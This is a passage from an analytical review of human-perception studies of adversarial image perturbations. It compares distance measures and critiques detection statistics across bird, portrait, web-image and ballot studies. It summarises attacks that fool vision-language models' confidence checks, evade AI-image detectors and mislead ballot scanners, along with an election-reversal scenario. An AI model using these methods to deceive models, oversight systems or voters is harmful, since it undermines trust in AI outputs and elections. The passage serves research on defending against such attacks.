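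Fezza and colleagues applied six attacks, each at five strengths, to 12 photographs, making 360 altered pictures. The original always appeared on the left and the altered version on the right, and the viewers knew this. They rated each altered picture on a scale from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying), where 4 meant perceptible but not annoying. The researchers then tested how well 18 distance measures predicted the average ratings. They fitted a curve for each measure and calculated the correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match. They also compared the rank orders, which don't depend on the curve.

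| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Correlation of rank orders |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |
| L0 (number of pixels changed) | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |

Of the 18 measures, the L-infinity norm did worst and MAD (Most Apparent Distortion), which is modelled on human vision, did best. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms in general are unsuitable for measuring what people see. Their figures support this for the L-infinity norm but much less for L2. L2 ranked the pictures better than SSIM did and tied with the peak signal-to-noise ratio. They tied because, for pictures of one size, that ratio is the L2 norm on a logarithmic scale. Only MAD ranked the pictures better than L2.

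The 0.517 comes from pooling six attacks that distribute their changes differently. DeepFool, for example, looks for the smallest overall change and can alter a few values a lot while leaving most of the picture almost untouched, so its L-infinity norm can be large when there is little to see. For a single attack that uses its full budget, a larger L-infinity norm means a more visible change, as the rise from 7% to 39% shows. The norm is therefore usable for comparing the same attack at 1/255 and 4/255, but poor for comparing different attacks.

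The ratings also range from invisible changes to heavy damage. A high correlation over that range shows that a measure separates light damage from heavy damage, but it doesn't show at what point people start to see changes.

Pixel norms can also be large for changes that people hardly see. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) gives small rotations and shifts as examples. Moving a photograph one pixel to the right can change a value on the border between a black ear and a white sky by 200 levels or more, yet few people would notice. Small shifts and rotations can also fool classifiers, so an L-infinity budget of 4/255 excludes a whole group of inconspicuous attacks. The paper proposes limiting attacks by SSIM or LPIPS instead.

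### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures one small window at a time, for example 7 by 7 pixels, and averages the results. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical. For each window it multiplies three terms, which compare the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern:

SSIM = [(2μ₀μ + C₁) / (μ₀² + μ² + C₁)] × [(2σ₀σ + C₂) / (σ₀² + σ² + C₂)] × [(c + C₃) / (σ₀σ + C₃)]

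Here μ₀ and μ are the average values in the original and altered windows, σ₀ and σ are the standard deviations, and c is the covariance, which is high when the values in the two windows rise and fall together. The constants C₁, C₂ and C₃ keep the fractions stable in flat areas.

Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on what is already in the picture. Suppose an attack moves every value in a window up or down by four levels at random. With the usual constants, the score of a flat window falls from 1 to about 0.79. One-level noise would lower it to about 0.98. If the window contains a texture with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the four-level noise lowers the score only to about 0.995, which is a rough version of masking.

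SSIM still failed the test of Sen and colleagues. On the panda, the whole-picture change and the fast gradient sign attack had clearly different SSIM scores when each was just noticeable, although the scores should have matched. This is compatible with SSIM's good correlation in the laboratory ratings, because a measure can separate mild damage from severe damage and still be unreliable near the threshold. SSIM also works poorly on the small shifts that motivated Jordan and colleagues, since moving a picture by a pixel or two misaligns the pattern in every window.

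### LPIPS

LPIPS stands for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It compares the responses of a neural network to the two pictures, on the theory that a network trained to recognise photographs picks up many of the same features as people do. Laidlaw and colleagues calculate it like this:

1. Feed both pictures to the same network and record the responses at every layer.
2. At each position in a layer, rescale the responses so that their combined length is 1. Only their pattern then counts, and not their overall strength.
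3. Divide by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Subtract one picture's responses from the other's and take the L2 norm of the differences.

The original version of LPIPS also multiplies the responses by weights learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out because LPIPS had worked well without them.

Using their own viewing data, they compared the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each strength with the share of pairs that viewers called different. The correlation was 0.94 when they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, an older and fairly simple classifier. Even distances computed with untrained networks correlated better with viewers' judgements than the L2 norm did.

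Sen and colleagues had tried a seemingly similar approach, comparing responses in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, and found that it failed. On the macaw, the just noticeable projected gradient attack moved those responses by a median of 13.6, against 1.8 for scattered red values. But the attack targeted Inception-v3 itself, and attacks are designed to disturb their target's internal responses far more than the change in the picture warrants. The failure is therefore evidence against measuring an attack with the network it targets, but we can infer little from it about measurements with a different network.

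The 0.94 is a correlation between averages, so LPIPS could be much worse at predicting whether people will notice the change in a particular picture. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS in 2018, validated it with the same one-second task, and it may do less well when viewers have time to search.

LPIPS becomes less reliable when an attacker optimises against it. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that use an LPIPS limit in place of a pixel budget. At the same limit of 0.5, viewers called 9% of pairs different for Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent and 27% for the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack. Part of this gap could arise if the first attack often stopped short of its limit. But LPIPS is the output of a neural network, and strong optimisation against it favours changes that the network underrates, some of which people can see. The Lagrangian attack cut the accuracy of the most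 resistant ImageNet classifier in the study to 2.4%. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as "remaining imperceptible", but after the false-alarm correction, viewers noticed it about 24% of the time, more than three times as often as the L-infinity attack at 4/255.

### Measuring the distortion without claiming invisibility

Some recent papers report SSIM and LPIPS without claiming that the attack is invisible. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied systems that check a model's confidence before accepting its answer. Their white-box attack changes the confidence but not the answer. Some captioning attacks produce absurd replies that could warn a user, but here only the image could reveal the attack.

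They tested four vision-language models on three sets of questions, with a main budget of 8/255. On unaltered pictures, the usual confidence measures ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 72% to 83% of the time. Under the attack, this fell to 9% or less, so the models were usually more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. In the worst case, 84.8% of the wrong answers went from rejected to accepted, and the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%.

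Khanmohammadi and colleagues saved all 120,000 attacked pictures as 8-bit images before checking the budget and the answers, so the pictures also satisfy the rounding condition that many studies skip. In 7,042 cases, rounding to whole levels removed the perturbation completely.

In one of their control tests, harmless changes of a single level shifted Gemma-3-12B's next-token probabilities roughly twenty times as much as those of the other three models. Some models are evidently much more sensitive than others to one-level changes, even when the changes aren't designed to affect them.

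To judge how visible the attack was, they compared it with two everyday operations: saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and trimming two pixels and resizing. They describe the perturbation as small, note that close inspection reveals it in a minority of pictures, and "make no claim of invisibility".

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) presents 216,000 adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. The researchers computed the perturbations on seven detectors together so that they would also fool other detectors, and they often did. At 8/255, the score of a recent detector called DDA fell from 0.93 to 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. Storing the images as PNG files made almost no difference.

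| Change | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Confidence attack, 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| RAID, 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| RAID, 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| RAID, 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The measured size of the crop depends heavily on the measure. It is about as large a change as the confidence attack by LPIPS but far larger by SSIM, although most people would probably find a slight crop harder to notice than grain.

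Eddoubi and colleagues write that a low LPIPS value supports the claim that measured distortion is low, but not the claim that people can't see the change. They therefore don't call their own perturbations imperceptible, though their abstract uses the word to describe what attackers in general can do.

Neither group tested viewers. Their LPIPS values can't simply be converted into detection rates using Laidlaw and colleagues' data, because LPIPS distances depend on the network and on whether the calculation includes the learned weights. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' comparisons, AlexNet gave distances about twice as large as another network did. However, Laidlaw and colleagues did show viewers a different attack at 8/255, and the viewers called 39% of the pairs different, so both groups' caution looks sensible.

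## Bird photographs judged by 330 people and by classifiers

The one-second pair study started at 2/255, so it has no data on 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked people to judge photographs at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and attacked classifiers at the same budgets using the same collection of pictures. Their results show roughly how often a model fails at each budget and how often a person would notice the change.

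### The survey

The photographs came from CUB-200-2011, a collection of pictures of 200 bird species. Redgrave and Czajka resized them to 224 by 224 pixels and picked five per species at random, for a pool of 1,000. They made one set of perturbed versions by attacking a ResNet50 classifier and another by attacking a DenseNet121, and each participant saw only one set.

The researchers recruited 330 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant first saw an unaltered picture and one perturbed at 8/255, and learned that the task was to say whether each picture had been perturbed. A second example paired an unaltered picture with one perturbed at 1/255, to show that the changes might be hard to see. Participants then judged 50 pictures, which were ten photographs each shown unaltered and at four perturbation budgets.

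That comes to 3,300 judgements per budget. A rate based on that many answers should be accurate to within a few percentage points, and no single photograph can have affected it much, because there were 1,000 in the pool.

Redgrave and Czajka write that people "almost always missed" perturbations at the smallest budgets. Participants called the picture perturbed more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

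### Sensitivity and d-prime

As in the pair study, the detection rate, H, means little without the false-alarm rate, F. The usual way to combine them is a measure called d-prime, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives for yes-or-no judgements as:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A viewer who says "perturbed" for 84% of the perturbed pictures and 16% of the clean ones has a d-prime of about 2. A viewer who says "perturbed" equally often for both kinds has a d-prime of 0, whether that is 5% of the time or 95%.

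Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate in a chart but don't state it in their text. The answers at 1/255 suggest a rough ceiling, because people are unlikely to call clean photographs perturbed more often than faintly perturbed ones. Redgrave and Czajka write that people "almost always missed" the perturbations at 1/255. If that means at least four times in five, the ceiling is about 20%. The table also includes 30%, in case they used the phrase loosely.

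| False-alarm rate | d-prime at 4/255, if viewers detect 50% | d-prime at 8/255, if viewers detect 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.49 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.12 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 1.37 |

The values in each row are minimums because the actual detection rates were above 50% and 80%. In every row, participants could tell pictures at 4/255 from clean ones better than chance. With a 20% false-alarm rate and equal numbers of clean and perturbed pictures, they would have been right about 65% of the time.

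The result at 1/255 is harder to interpret. If participants had called 12% of those pictures perturbed and 8% of the clean ones, they would have missed 88% of the attacks, which fits "almost always". But their d-prime would have been about 0.2, so the change wouldn't be strictly imperceptible. With 3,300 judgements of each kind, a four-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance.

A low detection rate therefore isn't enough to show that a change is imperceptible. SCOOTER (Fazlija, 2025), a framework for human studies of adversarial images, tests for imperceptibility using equivalence bounds. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference between viewers' ratings of clean and altered pictures they would consider negligible, then test whether the actual difference is smaller. Redgrave and Czajka report no such test.

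### Knowing what to look for

The 8/255 example taught participants what a perturbation looks like. That should raise d-prime, because they could then search for the texture in the sky behind a bird. The instructions also told them that some pictures had been altered, which probably made them more willing to answer "perturbed" when unsure. Being more willing to give that answer raises both detections and false alarms and leaves d-prime about the same.

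Panebianco (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, found signs of this kind of suspicion in a survey of 127 people. They saw single pictures, either clean or perturbed at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 levels), and rated how much each might have been altered. Before seeing the first picture, they said whether they knew what an adversarial example was. Those who didn't know were more "paranoid" in their ratings. An unfamiliar term at the start of a survey may be enough to make people suspect ordinary photographs. Redgrave and Czajka's participants at least saw two clean examples, which may have reassured them that some blur and camera noise was normal.

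The effect of the 1/255 example is less clear. It showed participants that a perturbed picture can look clean, which may have led some to guess "perturbed" more often and others to stop looking for faint changes.

### Seeing the same bird five times

Each photograph appeared in five versions, so participants could compare one version with their memory of an earlier one. If the order was random, a participant had a three in four chance of seeing a cleaner version of the same bird before the 4/255 version, and a four in five chance before the 8/255 version.

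People seem to detect perturbations better when they can compare images. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) describes two surveys, each with 25 paid workers, who judged whether images had been perturbed. One survey showed single images and the other showed pairs. For an attack that only changed the predicted category, accuracy was 49.8% with single images and 58.8% with pairs. For an attack that also had to make the model's explanation fit the wrong category, accuracy was 85.0% and 95.7%. Both gains were about ten points, but the groups were small. Comparison probably helped less in the bird survey, because participants saw other birds between the two versions and had to remember the earlier one.

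Seeing the same bird more than once could also have made changes at the small budgets harder to detect. The 1/255 version looks clean by comparison after the 8/255 version, so participants may have been more inclined to judge it unaltered. A survey with only clean pictures and pictures at 1/255 would avoid this, and its participants might detect the changes somewhat more often.

### When four pictures in five are perturbed

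Only ten of the 50 pictures were clean. People tend to report a target more readily when they expect one. Researchers describe this as a change in the criterion, the cut-off for saying yes, where 0 is neutral and a positive value means leaning towards no. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, people had a criterion of 0.53 after a block of trials in which 20% contained a target, and 0.20 after a block in which 80% did.

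For a viewer with a d-prime of 1, a criterion shift of that size, from 0.53 to 0.20, raises detections from 49% to 62% and false alarms from 15% to 24%, even though the viewer sees no better than before. "A majority at 4/255" could come about in the same way, so the false-alarm rate is essential for interpreting it.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches with a target in about half the trials. Rare targets made people much more reluctant to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell whether one was present (d-prime). The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, because the less precise studies tended to report larger effects. The increase was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been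 right.

Redgrave and Czajka don't mention giving people feedback, which can affect how much people respond to base rates. In Wolfe (2022), *How one block of trials influences the next*, hundreds of people used an app to judge photographs of skin lesions one at a time, with melanoma in either 20% or 50% of them. The difference in base rate changed people's criterion for calling a lesion melanoma when the app told them the right answers. Without feedback, the change was small and not statistically significant.

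Participants in the bird survey could only guess the base rate from what they saw. Someone who noticed the perturbation at 4/255 and 8/255 but not at the two smaller budgets would have thought that 40% of the pictures were perturbed, when the true share was 80%. The unusual base rate therefore probably inflated the results less than it first seems, and it may not have affected some participants at all.

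The choice of photographs may also matter. Bird pictures often have open sky or out-of-focus leaves behind the subject, which should make perturbations easier to find than in photographs of, say, crowded streets.

Most of these features raise detection rates above those in everyday viewing, so the poor performance at 1/255 is more convincing than the good performance at 4/255. If people who have just seen examples and are looking for perturbations miss nearly all the one-level changes, someone scrolling past a photograph will hardly ever notice one.

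### A survey with very different rates

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates on a similar task. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, targets vision-language models whose weights the attacker doesn't have. Participants saw 25 perturbed and 25 unmodified images in random order and labelled each one. Although they knew to look for perturbations, they identified only 27.4% of the perturbed images at 8/255, compared with over 80% in the bird survey. At 16/255, they identified 42%.

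The even split between clean and perturbed images could explain some of the gap, but the choice of attack may explain more. In a second test, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were perturbed, although all 40 were, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from each of M-Attack and M-Attack-V2.

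The 80% detection rate from the bird survey therefore applies to perturbations computed on two particular classifiers, not to 8/255 perturbations in general. Redgrave and Czajka trained each classifier design in several ways and don't say which version they attacked for the survey, although that could affect how visible the changes were.

### The classifiers' results

The survey is a side experiment in a paper about training. Redgrave and Czajka wanted to reduce the accuracy that models lose on unaltered pictures when they go through adversarial training. They suspected that this training makes a model ignore delicate but useful details, such as the markings that separate two species. Their method, SIP-AT, leaves the important parts of each training picture alone:

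δ′ = δ × (1 − M)

Here δ is the usual adversarial perturbation, and M is a map with a 1 for every value that matters and a 0 for the rest. For the birds, M came either from outlines that people had drawn or from a classifier's gradient. The restriction applies only during training, so AutoAttack could change the whole picture in the tests.

All the models in this table have a ResNet design, and the figures are average accuracies over five training runs.

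| Pictures and training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Birds, adversarial training | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
| Birds, friendly adversarial training | 53.19% | 43.95% | 35.26% | 20.89% | 5.60% |
| Birds, SIP-AT with computed maps | 57.21% | 43.97% | 31.68% | 13.67% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.67% | 39.15% | 6.46% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
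| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 70.90% | 14.42% | 1.82% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

Under a one-level attack, the ordinary bird classifier correctly labels about nine of the 5,794 test photographs. Random guessing among the 200 species would get about 29 right (0.5%). The same attack reduces an ordinary DenseNet121's accuracy from 76.88% to 0.05%.

Conventional adversarial training prevents most of this collapse, but the model then classifies only about a third of unaltered photographs correctly. SIP-AT recovers much of the lost accuracy, as does friendly adversarial training, an earlier method that trains on the mildest perturbations that still cause the model to misclassify. On the bird photographs, friendly adversarial training matches SIP-AT at 1/255 and beats it at every larger budget.

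At 1/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model keeps 43% of the accuracy it has on unaltered pictures, while the bird model keeps 0.2%. The number of categories explains part of the difference. Redgrave and Czajka used the same ResNet18 design for CIFAR-100, whose pictures are also 32 pixels wide but fall into a hundred categories instead of ten, and that model keeps only 20%. The bird model has to separate 200 species, many of which look alike, and its larger pictures give an attacker more values to change. It is also a different network, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, so we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributes.

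Redgrave and Czajka don't mention rounding the attacked pictures to whole levels before testing the classifiers. Ordinary screens show only whole levels, so the participants must have seen rounded pictures, and at 1/255 the classifiers may have judged slightly different ones. Rounding would probably leave the ordinary bird model's accuracy very low, since it is so close to zero, but the hardened models might do a little better on rounded pictures.

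### Are the smallest changes the most dangerous?

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that low budgets pose a greater risk than high ones, especially where a human operator works alongside the model. An operator who can see that a picture is noisy can work out why the model went wrong and correct the mistake, but at 1/255 the cause isn't visible.

Changing each pixel value by at most one level (1/255) is enough to make the ordinary bird classifier misclassify 99.8% of the photographs it had classified correctly. A larger change would cause almost no additional errors, and people would be more likely to notice it.

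With the hardened classifier, the attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the model and escaping notice. A rough estimate of the risk is the share of correct answers that the attack overturns multiplied by the share of perturbed pictures that participants missed. This assumes that the pictures that fool the model are as easy to spot as the others.

| Budget | Correct answers overturned | Missed by participants | Overturned and missed |
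|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 20% | nearly all | just under 20% |
| 2/255 | 36% | probably over half | about 18% to 36% |
| 4/255 | 61% | under half | under 31% |
| 8/255 | 87% | under 20% | under 17% |

The overturned answers are for the conventionally hardened ResNet50. The most dangerous perturbation size for this model is probably 2/255 or 4/255, since at 1/255 the attack is very hard to see but usually fails. CIFAR-10 could show the same pattern even without hardening, because the attack overturns 57% of the ordinary model's correct answers at 1/255 and 93% at 2/255. But nobody in this survey judged CIFAR-10 pictures.

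The estimate also depends on viewers being as alert as these participants. If an operator isn't expecting an attack and notices the changes in only one in ten pictures at 8/255, the last figure rises from under 17% to 78%, and 8/255 becomes the most dangerous size by far. If nobody is looking at the pictures, the largest budget is always at least as dangerous as the others, because it also permits all the smaller changes.

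Redgrave and Czajka write that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most failures at 8/255. But their participants had just seen examples, and most of the pictures they judged were perturbed. Suppose an operator checks 10,000 pictures, ten of which are attacks at 8/255, and flags 80% of the attacks and 10% of the clean pictures. That makes eight attacks and 999 false alarms. Someone who raised so many false alarms would soon become more cautious and miss more attacks. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. If an operator inspects a picture only after the model has made an obvious mistake, the operator's flags are more likely to be correct, because attacks will be more common among those pictures. But a layperson may not realise that a model has named the wrong species of sparrow.

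The survey results are a reason to reconsider the radius used in training. Redgrave and Czajka trained all their hardened bird models at 8/255, a size that participants usually noticed, and the conventional version lost more than half its accuracy on unaltered photographs. They suggest that perturbations this large may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks. Training at 2/255 or 4/255 might reduce accuracy less while still covering the changes people tend to miss, but they didn't test either radius.

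## Viewer tests on face photographs, web images and ballots

Researchers have collected human judgements of perturbed face photographs, web images and ballots, at budgets from 4/255 upwards. In the bird survey, an operator checking a classifier's work might notice a perturbation, but these three uses involve different viewers. People who perturb their own portraits to stop strangers copying their faces still want the portraits to look good. Someone who posts a doctored picture to mislead a chatbot needs people who see it to think it is ordinary. A person who tampers with ballots needs every voter in the race to miss the change.

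### Portraits that resist copying

Anyone who downloads a handful of photographs of a person can train an image generator a little further on them and then generate images of that person in any setting. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) propose that people perturb their photographs before posting them. Their method uses projected gradient descent to find changes that make the generator learn the face badly.

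At 4/255, a score for how well the generated faces matched the real person fell from 0.69 to 0.51. Larger budgets protect better but change the owner's photograph more visibly. At 16/255, the generated pictures were almost unrecognisable. Some earlier methods used 32/255, which Xu and colleagues consider too easy to see.

Twenty-six volunteers took part in a visibility test. At each budget, each saw 30 pairs of photographs, three for each of ten photographed people, with the original and the perturbed version side by side. They were asked "Which image is perturbed?" and could answer the first, the second, or both the same. Across 780 judgements per budget, the volunteers were wrong 65.0% of the time at 4/255, 39.2% at 8/255 and 11.7% at 16/255.

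A volunteer who saw no difference and honestly answered "both the same" would have scored 0%, because every pair contained a perturbed picture. Volunteers scored 35% at 4/255, which Xu and colleagues call "statistically identical to random chance" because someone picking at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time. But people who see no difference have no reason to pick at random.

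What matters is how the wrong answers divide. Suppose volunteers who see the change always pick the right picture, and those who guess between the two pictures are right half the time. Lucky and unlucky guesses then cancel, which gives:

share of pairs in which the change was seen = right picture chosen − wrong picture chosen

Xu and colleagues report that volunteers picked the perturbed picture in 35% of pairs, but not how the other 65% divided between the wrong picture and "the same". The volunteers could therefore have seen the change in anywhere from 0% to 35% of pairs. The figure would be 0% if they chose the wrong picture as often as the right one, and 35% if they never chose the wrong picture. The bottom of the range seems unlikely, because volunteers who saw nothing would have had to pick a picture in 70% of pairs instead of answering "the same". However, the wording of the question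 may have encouraged some guessing, since it implies that one picture is perturbed.

The paper also cites average z-scores of −0.39, 0.28 and 1.23 as evidence, and takes the negative score at 4/255 to confirm that nobody could tell the pictures apart. These scores are almost exactly the accuracies of 35%, 61% and 88% converted to positions on a bell curve. They come from a model of choices between two items, in which zero means 50% correct, but the volunteers had three answers to choose from. A negative score therefore means only that they were right less than half the time.

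At 4/255 and 16/255, the volunteers' scores varied about as much as chance would produce with 30 judgements each. At 8/255 they varied about 1.5 times as much, so some volunteers were probably better than others at spotting the noise.

It isn't clear how much of the budget the perturbations used. Xu and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 59.95 dB for protected portraits, which would mean a typical change of a quarter of a level, whereas a perturbation that uses all of 4/255 has a ratio of 36.1 dB. They may have calculated the 59.95 dB figure on a different pixel scale, since their reported SSIM of 0.986 fits changes of about a level or more. If the 59.95 dB figure is right, the volunteers were looking for changes much fainter than the budget allows.

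### Web images, with clean ones mixed in

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports how often viewers flagged clean images, which the portrait test does not. In its survey of web images, viewers flagged 27.4% of perturbed images and 6.9% of clean ones at 8/255. At 16/255, they flagged 42% of perturbed images and 2% of clean ones.

Doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the detection rate by about half, but it roughly doubled viewers' ability to tell perturbed images from unperturbed ones, with d-prime rising from 0.88 to 1.85. Much of the gap between these two increases is due to a fall in false alarms. Noisier perturbed images probably give viewers a clearer idea of what to look for, so they stop suspecting ordinary grain.

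These viewers were very reluctant to call anything perturbed. With the same ability to see the changes but no bias toward either answer, they would have been right about 67% of the time at 8/255 and 82% at 16/255. For someone posting a doctored picture, this reluctance matters most, because viewers who haven't been warned will be even more reluctant. An image moderator told to flag anything doubtful would catch more than 42% of these images.

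### Ballots

On many American paper ballots, voters fill in a small oval, or bubble, beside a name, and a scanner reads each bubble as blank or filled. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied a possible attack on scanners that use a neural network. The attacker would break into the firm that prints the ballots and add faint noise to the empty bubble beside one candidate, so that the network reads it as filled. The researchers tested the attack on standard research models, not on any machine in use.

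If the voter leaves that race blank, the candidate gains a vote. If the voter marks a rival, the machine detects two marks and should return the ballot. In one worked example, 12% of voters skip a race that the rival leads by two percentage points. Misreading one perturbed bubble in ten is enough to reverse the result, assuming some voters resubmit a returned ballot unchanged.

Mahmood and colleagues, judging from examples they looked at themselves, treat budgets up to 8/255 as unnoticeable on a screen and 16/255 as unnoticeable in print. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) consulted six election security experts. Each expert looked at charts of printed and scanned bubbles, arranged from the weakest perturbation to the strongest, and, for each of four classifiers, chose the level they considered undetectable.

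| Classifier attacked | Chose 4/255 | Chose 8/255 | Chose 16/255 | Chose 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SVM | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Kamal and colleagues describe the choice of 16/255 as a majority vote, but it was only the most common answer, with 10 of the 24 votes. An expert who accepts 32/255 presumably accepts 16/255 too, which would bring the total to 15. For CaiT, though, all six experts set the limit at 4/255 or 8/255, and Kamal and colleagues still attacked it at 16/255 in their main tests. Perturbations computed on different models look different at the same budget, and a single limit does not account for this.

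The experts also knew that every bubble was perturbed, and the charts included no clean bubbles. They were giving an opinion about what people would notice, which is a reasonable way to pick a working value but doesn't measure anyone's ability to detect the noise.

### What printing and scanning do

A black-and-white laser printer imitates grey by dithering, printing more black dots for a darker shade. The printer Mahmood and colleagues used places 1,200 dots per inch, and their bubble images have 200 pixels per inch, so each pixel covers a square of 36 possible dots. One dot therefore changes a pixel's shade by roughly seven grey levels. A change of one or four levels in a single pixel is less than one dot, so the printer has to round it to a whole dot or to nothing. Dots in neighbouring pixels can keep the average shade about right, but the exact pixel-to-pixel pattern that the attack depends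 on is lost.

The scanned bubbles were darker and noisier than the originals, and software then had to straighten and align each page, which blends neighbouring pixels. Even on bubbles without an attack, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 99% to under 90%. Mahmood and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to clean up the scans, which may also have removed some of the attack.

Kamal and colleagues compared the perturbations they had designed with those in the scanned images. For the L-infinity attack, the root-mean-square difference was 0.062. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 16 levels, as much as their main budget allowed any pixel to change.

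The next table gives the share of 500 perturbed blank bubbles that each of the six classifiers in the 2025 study misread as filled, first from the digital file and then after printing and scanning.

| Classifier | 4/255, file | 4/255, printed | 8/255, file | 8/255, printed | 16/255, file | 16/255, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 77.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 3.8% |
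| CaiT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 100% | 86.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Twins | 95.6% | 15.8% | 100% | 15.8% | 100% | 15.6% |

At 4/255, the attack fooled three of the classifiers on the digital images, but after printing and scanning it clearly affected only Twins. Twins misread 15.8% of the perturbed bubbles and none of the clean ones, so an attack at 4/255 can still work after printing. Its error rate was almost the same at every budget up to 64/255. The 1.6% error rate for the SVM, a simple linear classifier, isn't evidence of even a weak effect, because the same model misread 15.2% of clean blank bubbles after printing.

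"16/255 in print" is therefore a budget for the file sent to the printer. The change on the page differs from the change in the file, and neither study measured how it looks to a voter. The larger budget may go unnoticed on paper because clean bubbles also print with speckles. The bubbles are also small, about 5 by 6 mm, so at reading distance their pixels form a finer grain than those of the monitor described earlier, and people need more contrast to see a finer grain.

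An L-infinity cap may also be a poor choice for attacks that will be printed. Kamal and colleagues tried attacks that limit the sum of all the changes instead, which allows a few large ones. They settled on a limit of 20 on the 0 to 1 scale, while a 16/255 cap on a 2,000-pixel bubble permits a total of about 125. Yet after printing, the attack with the smaller total did more harm to three of the four classifiers. VGG-16 classified every bubble correctly under the L-infinity attack, but only 70.8% under the other. Large isolated changes probably survive dithering better than faint ones spread across the bubble, although none of the measures Kamal and colleagues tried explained which attacks survived.

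### How much a small sample can rule out

| Material | Viewers | Task | Medium | Budgets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 26 volunteers | Pick the perturbed picture of two, or "same" | Digital images | 4, 8, 16/255 | Wrong 65.0%, 39.2%, 11.7% |
| Web images | Ten groups | Label single images clean or perturbed | Digital images | 8, 16/255 | Flagged 27.4%, 42%; false alarms 6.9%, 2% |
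| Ballots, 2025 | The researchers | Inspect examples | Screen and print | 4 to 255/255 | Limits of 8/255 on screen, 16/255 in print |
| Ballots, 2026 | Six experts | Choose an undetectable level | Printed, then scanned | 4 to 255/255 | 16/255 most common, 10 of 24 choices |

It is much easier for studies like these to show that people see a large change than to show that they can't see a small one. At 16/255, for example, the portrait volunteers were right 88% of the time, which lucky guessing can't plausibly explain.

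Suppose viewers call 10% of identical pairs different and 14% of perturbed pairs, so they sometimes see the change. A study with 100 independent judgements of each kind would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in seven. The other six times, a reader could mistake the lack of a significant difference for evidence that the change was imperceptible. Raising the chance of detecting the difference, called statistical power, to four in five would take about 1,000 judgements of each kind.

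Repeated judgements of the same few pictures weaken the evidence further. The 780 portrait judgements at 4/255 cover 30 photographs of ten people. If the judgements were independent, the true accuracy would probably lie between 32% and 38%. A modest correlation of 0.05 between judgements of the same photograph would widen that range to 30–40%. In the web study, the ten groups agreed to within about two percentage points, but each viewer saw only 25 perturbed images. If the groups saw the same images, their agreement is weak evidence about others.

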